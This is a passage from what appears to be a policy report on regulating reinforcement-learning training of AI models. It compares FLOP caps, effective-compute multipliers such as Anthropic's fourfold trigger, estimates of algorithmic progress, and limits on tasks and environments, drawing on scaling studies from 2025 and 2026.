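The strongest evidence that FLOPs predict capability gains comes from outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, with budgets from 10^14 to 10^19 FLOP. These budgets are tiny by the standards of language models, but they let the researchers repeat each run several times and test predictions at 10 and 100 times the compute used to make them.

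Zheng and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess and express the odds of one player beating another. Both games have a single player, so they gave every pair of agents the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Elo rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with ten times the FLOPs of another would therefore beat it on roughly four levels out of five.

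The line predicted results at 10^18 FLOP to within about 6 percentage points of win rate. At 10^19 FLOP, it overestimated performance in both games by about 80 Elo points, or 11 percentage points of win rate. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in FLOP added about 98 points, less than half of what the line predicted, although Zheng and colleagues tried only one model size at that scale.

The regularity depended on Zheng and colleagues choosing the model size, batch size and learning rate afresh for each budget, using rules they had fitted on smaller runs. The line describes FLOPs that are used efficiently, and a regulator comparing companies couldn't assume that.

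The ordinary game score tracked FLOPs much less closely than Elo did. In Craftax it didn't follow a straight line even over the range used for fitting, and the forecast at 10^18 FLOP was far off. Between 10^14 and 3 × 10^14 FLOP, a smaller model overtook a larger one, apparently because the agents were switching from fighting enemies to entering a dungeon and were forgetting how to fight. Given such effects, Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting a scaling law for every RL environment. Elo also measures only how agents compare with others in the same group. For a safety rule, whether an agent can enter the dungeon at all is more relevant, and that kind of ability appeared abruptly.

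### Ord's case that RL compute scales poorly

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, wrote in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that RL compute for language models has to grow enormously for a modest gain in capability, and that developers would soon be unable to afford it.

He starts with two charts that OpenAI published alongside o1, each showing its score on AIME, a competition for American school students, over a hundredfold increase in compute. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, which let it write a longer chain of reasoning, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart is consistent with this, with the score rising from about 26% to 88%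 over four tenfold increases in RL compute, from early in o1's training to the end of o3's.

Ord then looks for the same trade-off between RL compute and reasoning length on other tests. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. His rule of thumb is that multiplying RL compute by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the length of reasoning by the square root of that factor. Ten times the RL compute is therefore equivalent to about three times the reasoning, and 10,000 times the RL compute to 100 times the reasoning.

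Scaling up RL added little to total training compute while RL was a small part of it. If RL goes from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total rises by only about 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and beyond that each tenfold increase in RL raises the total nearly tenfold. Ord thought that RL compute had already matched pretraining compute for xAI's Grok 4 and that xAI's rivals were close. He expected perhaps another 10-fold or 100-fold increase in RL, bringing "another jump or two in reasoning ability", after which RL could no longer grow without a large increase in total compute.

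He also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one step between GPT generations, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. This is the weakest part of his argument, because it depends on a conversion from pretraining to reasoning length that he takes partly from research on board games and then multiplies by his own exchange rate. He calls the result an educated guess.

If the exchange rate is about right, a FLOP count needs the right order of magnitude but little precision beyond that. In the middle of the AIME curve, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds roughly 15 points. The 37% uncertainty in Thomson's RL total would then correspond to only about 2 points, while the difference between assuming 5% and 56% utilisation for the same chips would correspond to about 16.

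### Information per FLOP

Ord offers a reason for the poor returns in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model predicts every token and then sees the right answer. Each token is one of 50,000 to 100,000 options, so seeing it provides at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. As a check, Ord divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by roughly 10^13 training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

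In RL with a pass-or-fail verifier, a rollout provides at most one bit of information. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token for a reasoning problem that takes more than 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 for a long software task that needs a million. A rollout reaches the one-bit maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a pass rate of 2%, near the minimum that several environment developers aim for, it provides about 0.14 bits on average.

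Ord cautions that these numbers are upper limits, and that a model may not learn everything available in either kind of training. He adds that partial credit could provide more than one bit, though probably not many more that a model could use, and that a bit about whether a repair worked may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a web forum comment.

This explanation also doesn't fully account for the charts. If RL provided a fixed fraction of the information per FLOP, the model would need more compute to reach any given score, but the slope on a logarithmic chart would stay the same. For the slope to be shallower, the information per FLOP has to fall as training proceeds. Longer answers could plausibly explain this, since the average answer grew tenfold in the ByteDance run that He and colleagues followed. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times the compute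 allows only 10 times the steps, which would halve the slope.

### Objections to the argument

Ord's evidence on training curves comes from one company and one competition. He acknowledges this but argues that other leading companies have models of similar quality, so none of them can be scaling much better. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because companies could reach similar quality with different mixtures of pretraining, data and RL. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is weaker than it looks, since Ord has no published figure for GPT-5's RL compute. He observes a gap about as large as a tenfold increase in RL compute would produce and treats it as fitting the pattern.

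The slope may also be specific to the methods of 2024 and 2025. In Khatri and colleagues' mathematics runs, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain took only three to five times as much compute. The two results are compatible because Khatri's percentages are shares of the gain available to one recipe, while Ord's are scores on a fixed test. A long climb like OpenAI's could be a series of short S-curves, in which developers keep raising the ceiling with longer answers, larger batches and new tasks. In that case, the 10,000-fold figure combines the effect of compute with that of everything else that changed.

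The most important reply is that an exchange rate between training and reasoning length applies only where the less-trained model could have succeeded by thinking for longer. Ord notes that scores sometimes level off below 80% however much a model writes. He attributes most of the gain to models' ability to make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, but by his own account that ability came from RL. Text on the web contains few complete records of someone working through a software repair over 249 turns, and a base model that lacks the habit of testing and revising its work may gain little from thinking for longer.

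Ord shares part of this view. He suggests that pretraining gives a model breadth and RL gives it depth in the areas a developer chooses, as with DeepMind's earlier agents, which played Go far better than any human but could do nothing else. This makes RL's inefficiency less reassuring for a limit on dangerous capabilities, because a run with poor returns on a broad set of tests could still make a model very good at finding software vulnerabilities if the developer trained it for that.

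### What 2026 adds to the forecast

A good test of Ord's forecast would need RL compute and scores for a series of models, as OpenAI once gave for o1 and o3. Most of the evidence from 2026 is instead about how much compute RL uses, and on that he looks broadly right. SemiAnalysis projects that post-training with RL will take more than half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by the end of the year, and a share that large can't grow tenfold again. RL at these companies can now expand only about as fast as their total chip supply, or through better methods.

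Cursor increased RL twentyfold for Composer 1.5, which shows that a smaller company starting from a lower level could still make large increases. By Ord's rule, this should have had the same effect as about 4.5 times as much reasoning, but Cursor didn't publish the figures needed to check.

Progress in 2026 isn't enough to show how well RL FLOPs track gains in capability. Ord predicted weaker returns from RL compute but expected models to keep improving through longer reasoning, at a higher price per answer. Renewed gains from pretraining may also have contributed, and someone who sees only the finished models can't separate these causes.

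### Effort and the spacing of triggers

A FLOP total limits how much practice a model can have had. With 10^23 FLOP, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and learns once from each rollout, at 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, can produce about 125 billion tokens. That is about 8 million rollouts of 16,000 tokens, or 125,000 rollouts of a million tokens. The developer can get more practice from the same FLOPs with a smaller or sparser model, and more learning from each rollout with a better method. But a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token can't attempt millions of long software tasks in a run of 10^20 FLOP.

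RL FLOPs track gains in capability best when one developer repeats one recipe on one base model with a similar mix of tasks. Khatri and colleagues found that three identical runs had performance ceilings within 1.5 percentage points of each other. This suggests a trigger based on growth, such as a new round of tests each time the developer multiplies the RL FLOPs on a given model by some factor. The factor would have to be small, because on the curve for the standard recipe, a fourfold increase can take a model from about 20% to 80% of its possible gain. A trigger at every tenfold increase could therefore miss nearly the whole rise. With a trigger at every doubling, the model could make at most about a third of its possible gain between rounds.

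## Effective compute: FLOPs adjusted for better methods

A test at every doubling of RL FLOPs works as long as the developer keeps the same recipe. If a new recipe gets twice as much learning from each FLOP, the model can make two doublings' worth of progress before the next test. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the FLOPs of a run by a factor m, which expresses how much better the method is than a reference method:

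effective compute = m × FLOPs

m = compute the reference method needs for a given score ÷ compute the new method needs for the same score

Suppose the reference recipe takes 9,000 GPU-hours to reach a 40% pass rate and a new recipe takes 3,000 on the same chips. The multiplier is 3, so a run of 10,000 GPU-hours with the new recipe counts as 30,000 effective GPU-hours.

To find the multiplier, a researcher trains with the reference method at several budgets and plots score against compute. The researcher then trains a model with the new method, reads off the curve how much compute the reference method needs to reach the same score, and divides that by the compute the new method used. In RL, one long run can supply the whole curve, because the researcher can test the model at intervals. Producing the curve still takes a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours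 of each run out of their fits because early progress was irregular, and in their main comparisons they fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked it against the next 8,000.

Effective compute comes from research on pretraining, where economists of AI wanted to separate progress due to larger budgets from progress due to better methods. They measured how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell each year. The EU and California thresholds count raw operations, but one leading developer wrote effective compute into its safety rules.

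### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, required a full round of safety testing once a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through one. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen fourfold, which Anthropic inferred from automated tests in risky subjects, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

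Anthropic defined a K-fold rise in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model equal to what the baseline model would have gained from K times the training compute. It planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mixture of datasets, such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. Under a stricter rule, if a model in pretraining matched or exceeded the effective compute of one that required stronger security, the company would pause training until that security was in place.

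The fourfold trigger largely did not cover RL. Anthropic measured improvements made after pretraining by calendar time because, in the policy's words, "we do not yet have a metric" for their effect. A large RL run could have started and finished between two rounds of testing, unless the executive in charge of the policy ordered an extra one. This gap mattered less in 2024, when RL runs were small, than it would now.

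Even for pretraining, Anthropic had trouble forecasting in effective compute. An earlier version of its policy required a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it had tested and a danger level. The company later acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence.

Version 2.2 also used effective compute to describe a dangerous pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading model had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024:

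4.2 (more compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (better post-training) ≈ 35

A model able to fit two such years into one would multiply effective compute by 35², which the company rounded to about 1,000. The factor of 3 for post-training was an informal estimate, and squaring the total magnifies any error in it. If the true factor were 1.5, the threshold would be about 310, and if it were 6, about 5,000.

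### What replaced the trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the fourfold trigger. The company now publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis between reports if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those already covered, though the policy does not define "significantly" with a number. For certain models that it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

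Anthropic still uses a measure related to effective compute in its threshold for automated AI research. It first set this threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under the latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is met if overall capabilities are progressing at twice the baseline pace for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. The baseline is the fastest pace the company has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, or the pace it would otherwise expect if that is faster.

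In a footnote's example, compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and a doubled pace would mean 81-fold. The older figure, also for two years of progress in one, was 1,000. Most of the difference comes from post-training. Without its factor of 3, the older yearly estimate falls from 35 to about 12, and the square of that is about 140. Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

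The change made the company's policy depend less on a measured quantity and more on the calendar and the company's own judgment. This avoids arguments over how to calculate a multiplier, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to, since someone with the data could at least dispute whether a fourfold rise had occurred.

### How fast methods improve

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about 3 times to about 60 times. The lower figure is standard. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on international limits to AI, attributes it to Ho and colleagues (2024). They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of about 3 each year from 2012 to 2023. Anthropic's figure of 2.8 is a version of the same estimate.

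*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares the same finding, expressed as a halving of pretraining compute every eight months, with two other figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the price of running a model that performs at a given level on benchmarks (standard tests), which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Counting only open models, which many firms can sell at close to cost, and dividing out cheaper hardware leaves a factor of about 3. The agreement between the three figures is less reassuring than it looks, because the first is for the compute used to pretrain a model, the second is an informed guess, and the third is for the cost of using a finished model.

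Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, explains that any one benchmark can track progress for only a short time, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The paper tries to get around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Its estimates of efficiency gains are "higher, but broadly consistent with prior work".

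MIRI's estimate is much higher. Its author combined Epoch AI's training compute figures with an index of benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each level on the index, the author drew a line over time through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold gain per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

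| Estimate | What became cheaper | Gain per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining to a set level, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 8 months |
| Amodei's guess | Training, as of 2025 | about 4× | 6 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, raw | Using a model of a set level | 5–10× | 4–5 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, adjusted | The same, for open models, without hardware gains | about 3× | 7½ months |
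| MIRI, median | All training to a set level, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2.9 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | about 60× | 2 months |

Several differences push MIRI's figure above the estimate by Ho and colleagues. It measures catch-up progress, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that somebody has already reached. A follower can use the leader's published methods and train on its models' outputs. MIRI's figure also covers later years and includes the effects of post-training, which Ho and colleagues largely leave out.

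Including post-training probably matters a great deal. DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero hardly changed the total training compute, but reasoning scores rose sharply. Under MIRI's method, nearly all of that rise would count as better methods. Part of the fast pace of 2023–2025 may therefore reflect the one-time arrival of large-scale RL. Now that RL takes a large share of the budget at some companies, more of the gains from it would count as compute.

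Benchmarks may exaggerate progress too. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, and that test questions leak into training data over time. The commenter also thinks 3 times a year is too low an estimate of catch-up progress because it ignores post-training and distillation. MIRI forecasts about 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

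This range is very wide for a regulator. If methods improved threefold in a year, the threshold in Scher's proposed ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^22 to allow the same capability. At the two ends of MIRI's interval, it would have to fall to 5 × 10^22 or 5 × 10^20. None of these estimates isolates RL. They can show that a fixed cap will allow more capability as methods improve, but they can't give the multiplier for a particular RL run.

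### Two RL methods and no single multiplier

An RL multiplier has to come from the methods' own curves, which have different ceilings. Suppose two methods follow the S-shaped law of Khatri and colleagues, both with a starting score of 0.20 and an exponent B of 1. Method 1, the reference, has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches its midpoint, half of its possible gain, at 10,000 GPU-hours. Method 2 is newer and reaches its midpoint at 2,000 GPU-hours, but its ceiling is only 0.50.

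With B equal to 1, the law can be rearranged to give the compute needed for a score R:

C = C_mid × (R − R₀) / (A − R)

To reach a score of 0.35, method 1 needs 10,000 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 6,000 GPU-hours and method 2 needs 2,000 × 0.15 / 0.15 = 2,000, so the multiplier for method 2 is 3. The multiplier is quite different at higher scores.

| Target score | Method 1, GPU-hours | Method 2, GPU-hours | Multiplier for method 2 |
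|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 16,700 | 10,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.475 | 22,000 | 22,000 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 26,400 | 58,000 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 70,000 | never reaches it | does not exist |

Suppose a rule allows 20,000 effective GPU-hours, in units of method 1. A regulator who measured the multiplier at a score of 0.35 would get about 3 and let a developer use method 2 for 6,700 hours. But 20,000 hours of method 1 give a score of about 0.467, which method 2 takes 16,000 hours to match, so the multiplier at the limit is 1.25. The regulator's measurement would be correct at a score of 0.35, but by applying it at the limit, the regulator would allow less than half of the compute that the rule was meant to allow.

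Effective compute also depends on which method is the reference. No amount of method 2 is worth more than 30,000 hours of method 1, because that is where method 1 passes method 2's ceiling of 0.50. A developer could run method 2 for a million hours and truthfully report just under 30,000 effective hours, and the report would not understate the model's performance. But if the regulator had made method 2 the reference, the effective compute of a 70,000-hour run of method 1 would be undefined, because no budget of method 2 gives the same result. Effective compute can only rank methods below the reference's ceiling, and the advances that most need a limit may be the ones that raise that ceiling.

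Real curves behave in the same way. Khatri and colleagues tested two settings that differed only in the maximum length of answers. By the same calculation, using their fitted constants and again starting from a score of 20%, the shorter limit reached a pass rate of 50% with about 4,300 GPU-hours, compared with 16,600 for the longer one, a multiplier of 3.9. The multiplier falls to about 2.1 at 60%, and there is none at 62% because the shorter limit has a ceiling of 61%.

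Near a ceiling, uncertainty in the fit alone can determine the result. That study's ceilings have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. On the fitted curve, the shorter limit needs about 17,400 GPU-hours to reach 60%. If its true ceiling were 63%, it would need 9,800, and if it were 59%, it would never reach 60%.

Measuring effective compute also requires knowing how the reference method would perform at sizes where nobody has run it, since a developer has little reason to train a large model with an inferior recipe. Extrapolation worked for the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, but it would have failed for their DeepSeek-style recipe, which became unstable.

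### Other models, other tests

A multiplier measured on one base model may not carry over to another. Tan and colleagues' slopes, which give the fall in error rate from extra compute, show how large the difference can be for the Qwen2.5 models. Suppose a new method removes 5% of the errors at every compute budget. The multiplier is the factor of extra compute that would have had the same effect under the old method:

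m = (1 / 0.95)^(1/k)

Here k is the slope for a given model size. The new method is equivalent to using 1.6 times the compute on the 72-billion-parameter model and about 4 times on the 7-billion-parameter model. On the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, the formula gives more than a million, because adding compute achieves almost nothing at that size. A developer and an auditor who tested the same improvement on models of different sizes would report very different amounts of effective compute, even if neither made a mistake.

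The choice of test can affect the multiplier just as much. For example, the small batches that Khatri and colleagues tried could have a better multiplier on problems like the training set than on outside benchmarks. The multiplier may differ more between subjects, since the models that Tan and colleagues trained on mathematics barely improved at code.

Averaging effective compute over several subjects, as Anthropic planned to do, still requires choosing how to weight them. If a new model's effective compute has risen eightfold on coding and not at all on science, averaging on a logarithmic scale with equal weights gives an overall rise of 2.8-fold, which is below a fourfold threshold for testing. With three-quarters of the weight on coding, the rise is 4.8-fold, and testing is required. A regulator concerned about cyber-attacks, which depend more on coding, could reasonably choose the heavier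 weight on coding, while a developer that sells a general-purpose assistant could just as reasonably choose equal weights.

### Who has the data

These choices would be easier to settle if outsiders could repeat the measurements. An auditor would need the old and new training recipes, the base model, and each recipe's scores at several levels of compute. Leading developers compete on these things. Anthropic promises to minimize redactions in its Risk Reports, but its listed reasons for redacting include trade secrets and "technical details of our models and training methodologies". Its external reviewers see nearly everything, but they are not allowed to disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

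This weakens one of the main arguments for regulating compute. Ansari gives three properties that make it a good target: large training runs are detectable, governments can restrict access to the chips, and FLOPs are quantifiable. These properties apply to the FLOPs in the formula, which an inspector could in principle estimate from chips and electricity, but not to m, which leaves no physical trace in a data center. A developer who found a much better method could report the old multiplier, and the hardware records wouldn't reveal the change.

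The developer could also pick a convenient target score. In the invented example, a company that uses method 2 can report a multiplier of 3 if it tests at a score of 0.35, or 1.7 if it tests at 0.45. If the rule leaves the score open, a company under a cap will choose 0.45, because the lower multiplier reduces the effective compute it has to report.

### A rough correction or a fixed figure

A FLOP limit that ignores better methods implicitly uses a fixed multiplier of 1. If methods improve threefold a year, that multiplier is wrong by a factor of 9 after two years, whereas the regulator's error in the example above was a factor of 2.4. A crude multiplier can therefore be much better than none, at least where the methods have similar ceilings.

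A simpler approach leaves a run's FLOP count unadjusted and changes the limit on a schedule. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose an international mechanism for halting large training runs, triggered by a FLOP threshold. Because better methods would make any fixed threshold outdated, they suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly using a broad set of capability tests. The panel would lower the threshold when a model reached a given level of capability with less compute than the previous best. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider the tests good enough for calibrating the threshold, but they don't want them to be the trigger itself because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

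This has practical advantages over a multiplier for each run. Every developer would face the same published number and could plan for it, and inspectors would only have to check FLOPs. The panel could measure progress with public recipes on open models, so it wouldn't need the companies' secrets. But it would miss any discoveries the leading companies had kept secret, and an efficient developer would be treated the same as a wasteful one.

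How often the panel would have to meet depends on the disputed rate, because an unchanged limit becomes twice as loose each time compute requirements halve. Ho and colleagues estimate that this takes about eight months, which a yearly or half-yearly review could handle. On MIRI's highest figure it takes two months, so a limit reviewed every six months would loosen by a factor of almost 8 before each correction. Catch-up estimates are the relevant ones if a limit is meant to prevent anyone from reaching a given dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the concern that soon after leading models can help novices develop biological weapons, those novices may have enough compute to train such models themselves. A rule that decides when a leading company must test its next model needs the slower rate of progress at the frontier.

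Legislators would also have to say whether the threshold should rise or fall. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a full vote of Parliament, but as Ansari observes, the Act contains no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues, whom he cites, propose raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, because the largest training runs keep growing and a fixed threshold covers more and more models. That makes sense if the threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day. If it is meant to keep models below a fixed level of danger, better methods are a reason to lower it. Unless the law states the threshold's purpose, a panel with the power to revise it could defend either change.

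Because tests of capability are still imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin on whatever number the panel chooses. In RL, that margin would have to cover private methods as well as measurement error. A cap with such a large margin would stop many harmless runs, whereas a trigger with the same margin would mostly cause some tests to happen earlier than necessary.

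## Environments and tasks as the quantity to limit

A limit on FLOPs, adjusted or not, assumes that a lack of compute holds RL back. Many people in the industry think good tasks are scarcer. Barber and Denain concluded from their interviews that a developer without varied, well-made tasks risks wasting much of any additional compute, and that making such tasks has become a key bottleneck. If they are right, a regulator could slow RL by limiting tasks and environments, without restricting chips.

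### The price of 100,000 tasks

Developers make a growing share of their tasks themselves and buy the rest from specialist startups and from companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labeled data. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though they rarely heard $20,000 for complex software engineering. Environments are priced separately. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, at about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

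Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL. For 100,000 tasks, the sums are:

| | $200 per task | $2,000 per task | $20,000 per task (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Compute | $240 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| Total | $260 million | $440 million | $2.24 billion |
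| Tasks as a share of the total | 8% | 45% | 89% |

The table leaves out the environments, but fifty copies of complex products at $300,000 each would add only $15 million. At the usual prices, compute costs more than tasks. The technology news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, and training on them would take another $1.2 billion of compute at Mechanize's rate. At $200 per task, it would buy 5 million tasks, which would need $12 billion of compute. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026.

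Mechanize has an interest in a high estimate, since a high compute bill makes expensive tasks look like a good purchase. Its figure also can't hold for all RL. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used roughly 1.9 GPU-hours per mathematics problem. Thomson Reuters' figures imply a price of about $5 per GPU-hour, which makes about $10 per problem, less than a hundredth of Mechanize's figure.

Interviewees described a shortage of supervision more than of money. Several said that the hardest part of growing was keeping quality up. One founder said that finding experts is not hard but managing them is, and a buyer has to make sure that contractors aren't handing the work to a language model. Another founder said that only the difficulty of making enough tasks at the required quality kept revenue from growing. Bad tasks also waste the compute used to train on them. If a tenth of 100,000 tasks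 were useless and the developer noticed only after training, it would have wasted $24 million of compute, more than the $20 million it paid for the whole set at $200 each.

### What makes a task teach

If a model never passes a task, it has no success to learn from, and the developer cannot tell whether the task is possible unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. Both are reasons for the usual minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%.

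A good set of tasks varies in difficulty, though. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a smooth spread of difficulty was very important, and another interviewee suggested a mix of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. Practice on the easier tasks can bring the 0% tasks within reach, but only if the tasks share skills. The model learns nothing from a thousand unrelated tasks that it never solves. A thousand related tasks of gradually increasing difficulty can support a long run.

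Developers' habit of dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time depends on a supply of new tasks. By Ord's measure, a rollout at that pass rate still provides up to 0.88 bits of information, six times as much as one at 2%. Developers move on because the model can learn something new from a harder task. If the number of tasks were capped, they would probably keep each one longer.

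Developers could also make their existing tasks harder. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes software that adds dependent steps to an environment in rounds, each building on the last. Models succeeded less often on the harder versions in all 18 comparisons. The paper also tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on worked solutions without scoring its own attempts. Solutions from the harder versions produced better models than solutions from the originals in all nine comparisons. A developer that replaced its old environments with the harder versions would have the same number as before.

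### What counts as one environment

A copy of a spreadsheet program may hold hundreds of tasks, while a code repository commonly holds one, because setting up another repository is relatively easy. A cap of 1,000 environments would therefore allow about 1,000 repository tasks or several hundred thousand spreadsheet tasks. Barber and Denain note that the industry has no standard meaning for "environment", which some people use for a single container with one task and others for a whole collection.

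*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a more careful way to count. It separates the number of unique tasks, the number of distinct environment instances, and the average number of rollouts for each pairing of a task with an environment:

total rollouts = pairings × average rollouts per pairing

Suppose a developer has 300 tasks and runs 64 rollouts on each. The run could have just one environment instance if every task uses the same spreadsheet program, or 300 if each task uses a different repository. Both runs contain 19,200 rollouts. A cap on tasks or environments does not limit the average number of rollouts per task. The paper separately reports "world diversity", meaning the number of different repositories, apps or sites, because two instances can differ technically and still belong to the same world.

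Developers can also multiply the number of environments with little extra work. *CompoWorld* (2026) builds environments by combining reusable services, so every new training example can come with a new environment. With 20 services, there are 1,140 ways to choose three and 4,845 ways to choose four. Many combinations would make no sense, and the developer still has to connect the services and check the tasks. Even so, an inspector and a developer could reasonably disagree over whether the developer had built 20 environments or several thousand.

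### Gains from more environments

In most experiments, capability rises with the number of environments. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) turned code repositories into training environments and tested the trained model on NL2Repo, a benchmark of building complete repositories. The score rose from 23.8% without these environments to 36.5% with 3,000 and 46.4% with 5,577. The increase is close to linear, at about 4.2 points per thousand environments up to 3,000 and 3.8 after that, with no sign of a ceiling, although the paper describes the gains as more pronounced beyond 3,000.

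Other studies found that returns diminish much earlier. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of generated environments grew from 0 to 1,978, with smaller gains per environment after the first 500. About half of that rise came from one test, web search, which went from 7% to 47%. In *EnvScaler* (2026), the largest improvement came from the first 20 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained a model on only 85 environments and 2,575 tasks, and it still beat models trained on far more of both.

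These numbers aren't comparable because the environments are different kinds of things. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) treats the number of environments as a separate way to scale RL. Training on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over its four environments gave an 8-billion-parameter model better results on outside mathematics tests than training on 25,000 real contest problems. But those environments are four types of exercise about code, so a regulator could not compare that count with 5,577 repositories.

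Adding environments also tends to add training, so it is hard to know which caused the gain. The smaller sets in *EnvScaler* were subsets of one body of fine-tuning data, so fewer environments probably meant fewer examples. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) avoided this problem by fixing total compute while increasing the number of environment types to as many as 200, in tasks that combine images and text. Performance did not improve steadily and fell at some sizes, so the number of environments was a poor guide to what the model had learned. In one group of environments, one model trained on the whole mixture averaged 69.5, while separate models trained on one environment each averaged 70.4.

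### One training example

The most extreme evidence against counting tasks comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025). Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already specialized in mathematics, on a single problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training the same starting model on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score, and training it on two problems gave 74.8%.

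The problems that worked seemed ordinary. One asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. Its answer key gives 12.8, though the exact value is about 12.7, and before training the model already answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts. Within 100 steps of training, it learned to give the key's answer almost every time, yet its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose another 3.4 points over roughly the next 1,400 steps. A developer who followed the 70% rule would have dropped the problem almost immediately.

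Much of the ability seems to have been in the model before RL began. Wang and colleagues found that when they trained on many examples or on the full set, part of the improvement came from the model learning to put its answers in the expected format. In another experiment, they rewarded no answers and only trained the model to produce more varied output. This raised its MATH500 score by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 37.6-point gain from training on a single problem.

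The method needed fewer tasks but not necessarily less compute. Each training step used 1,024 rollouts, so the model had attempted the sail problem about 1.4 million times before it began to overfit. Its answers to that problem then mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages, while its answers to other problems stayed readable and accurate.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result, reporting that one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects works better than any natural one tested. The paper's explanation is that the skills a problem requires matter more than the number of problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning: A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make* (2026) also cites the one-example experiment.

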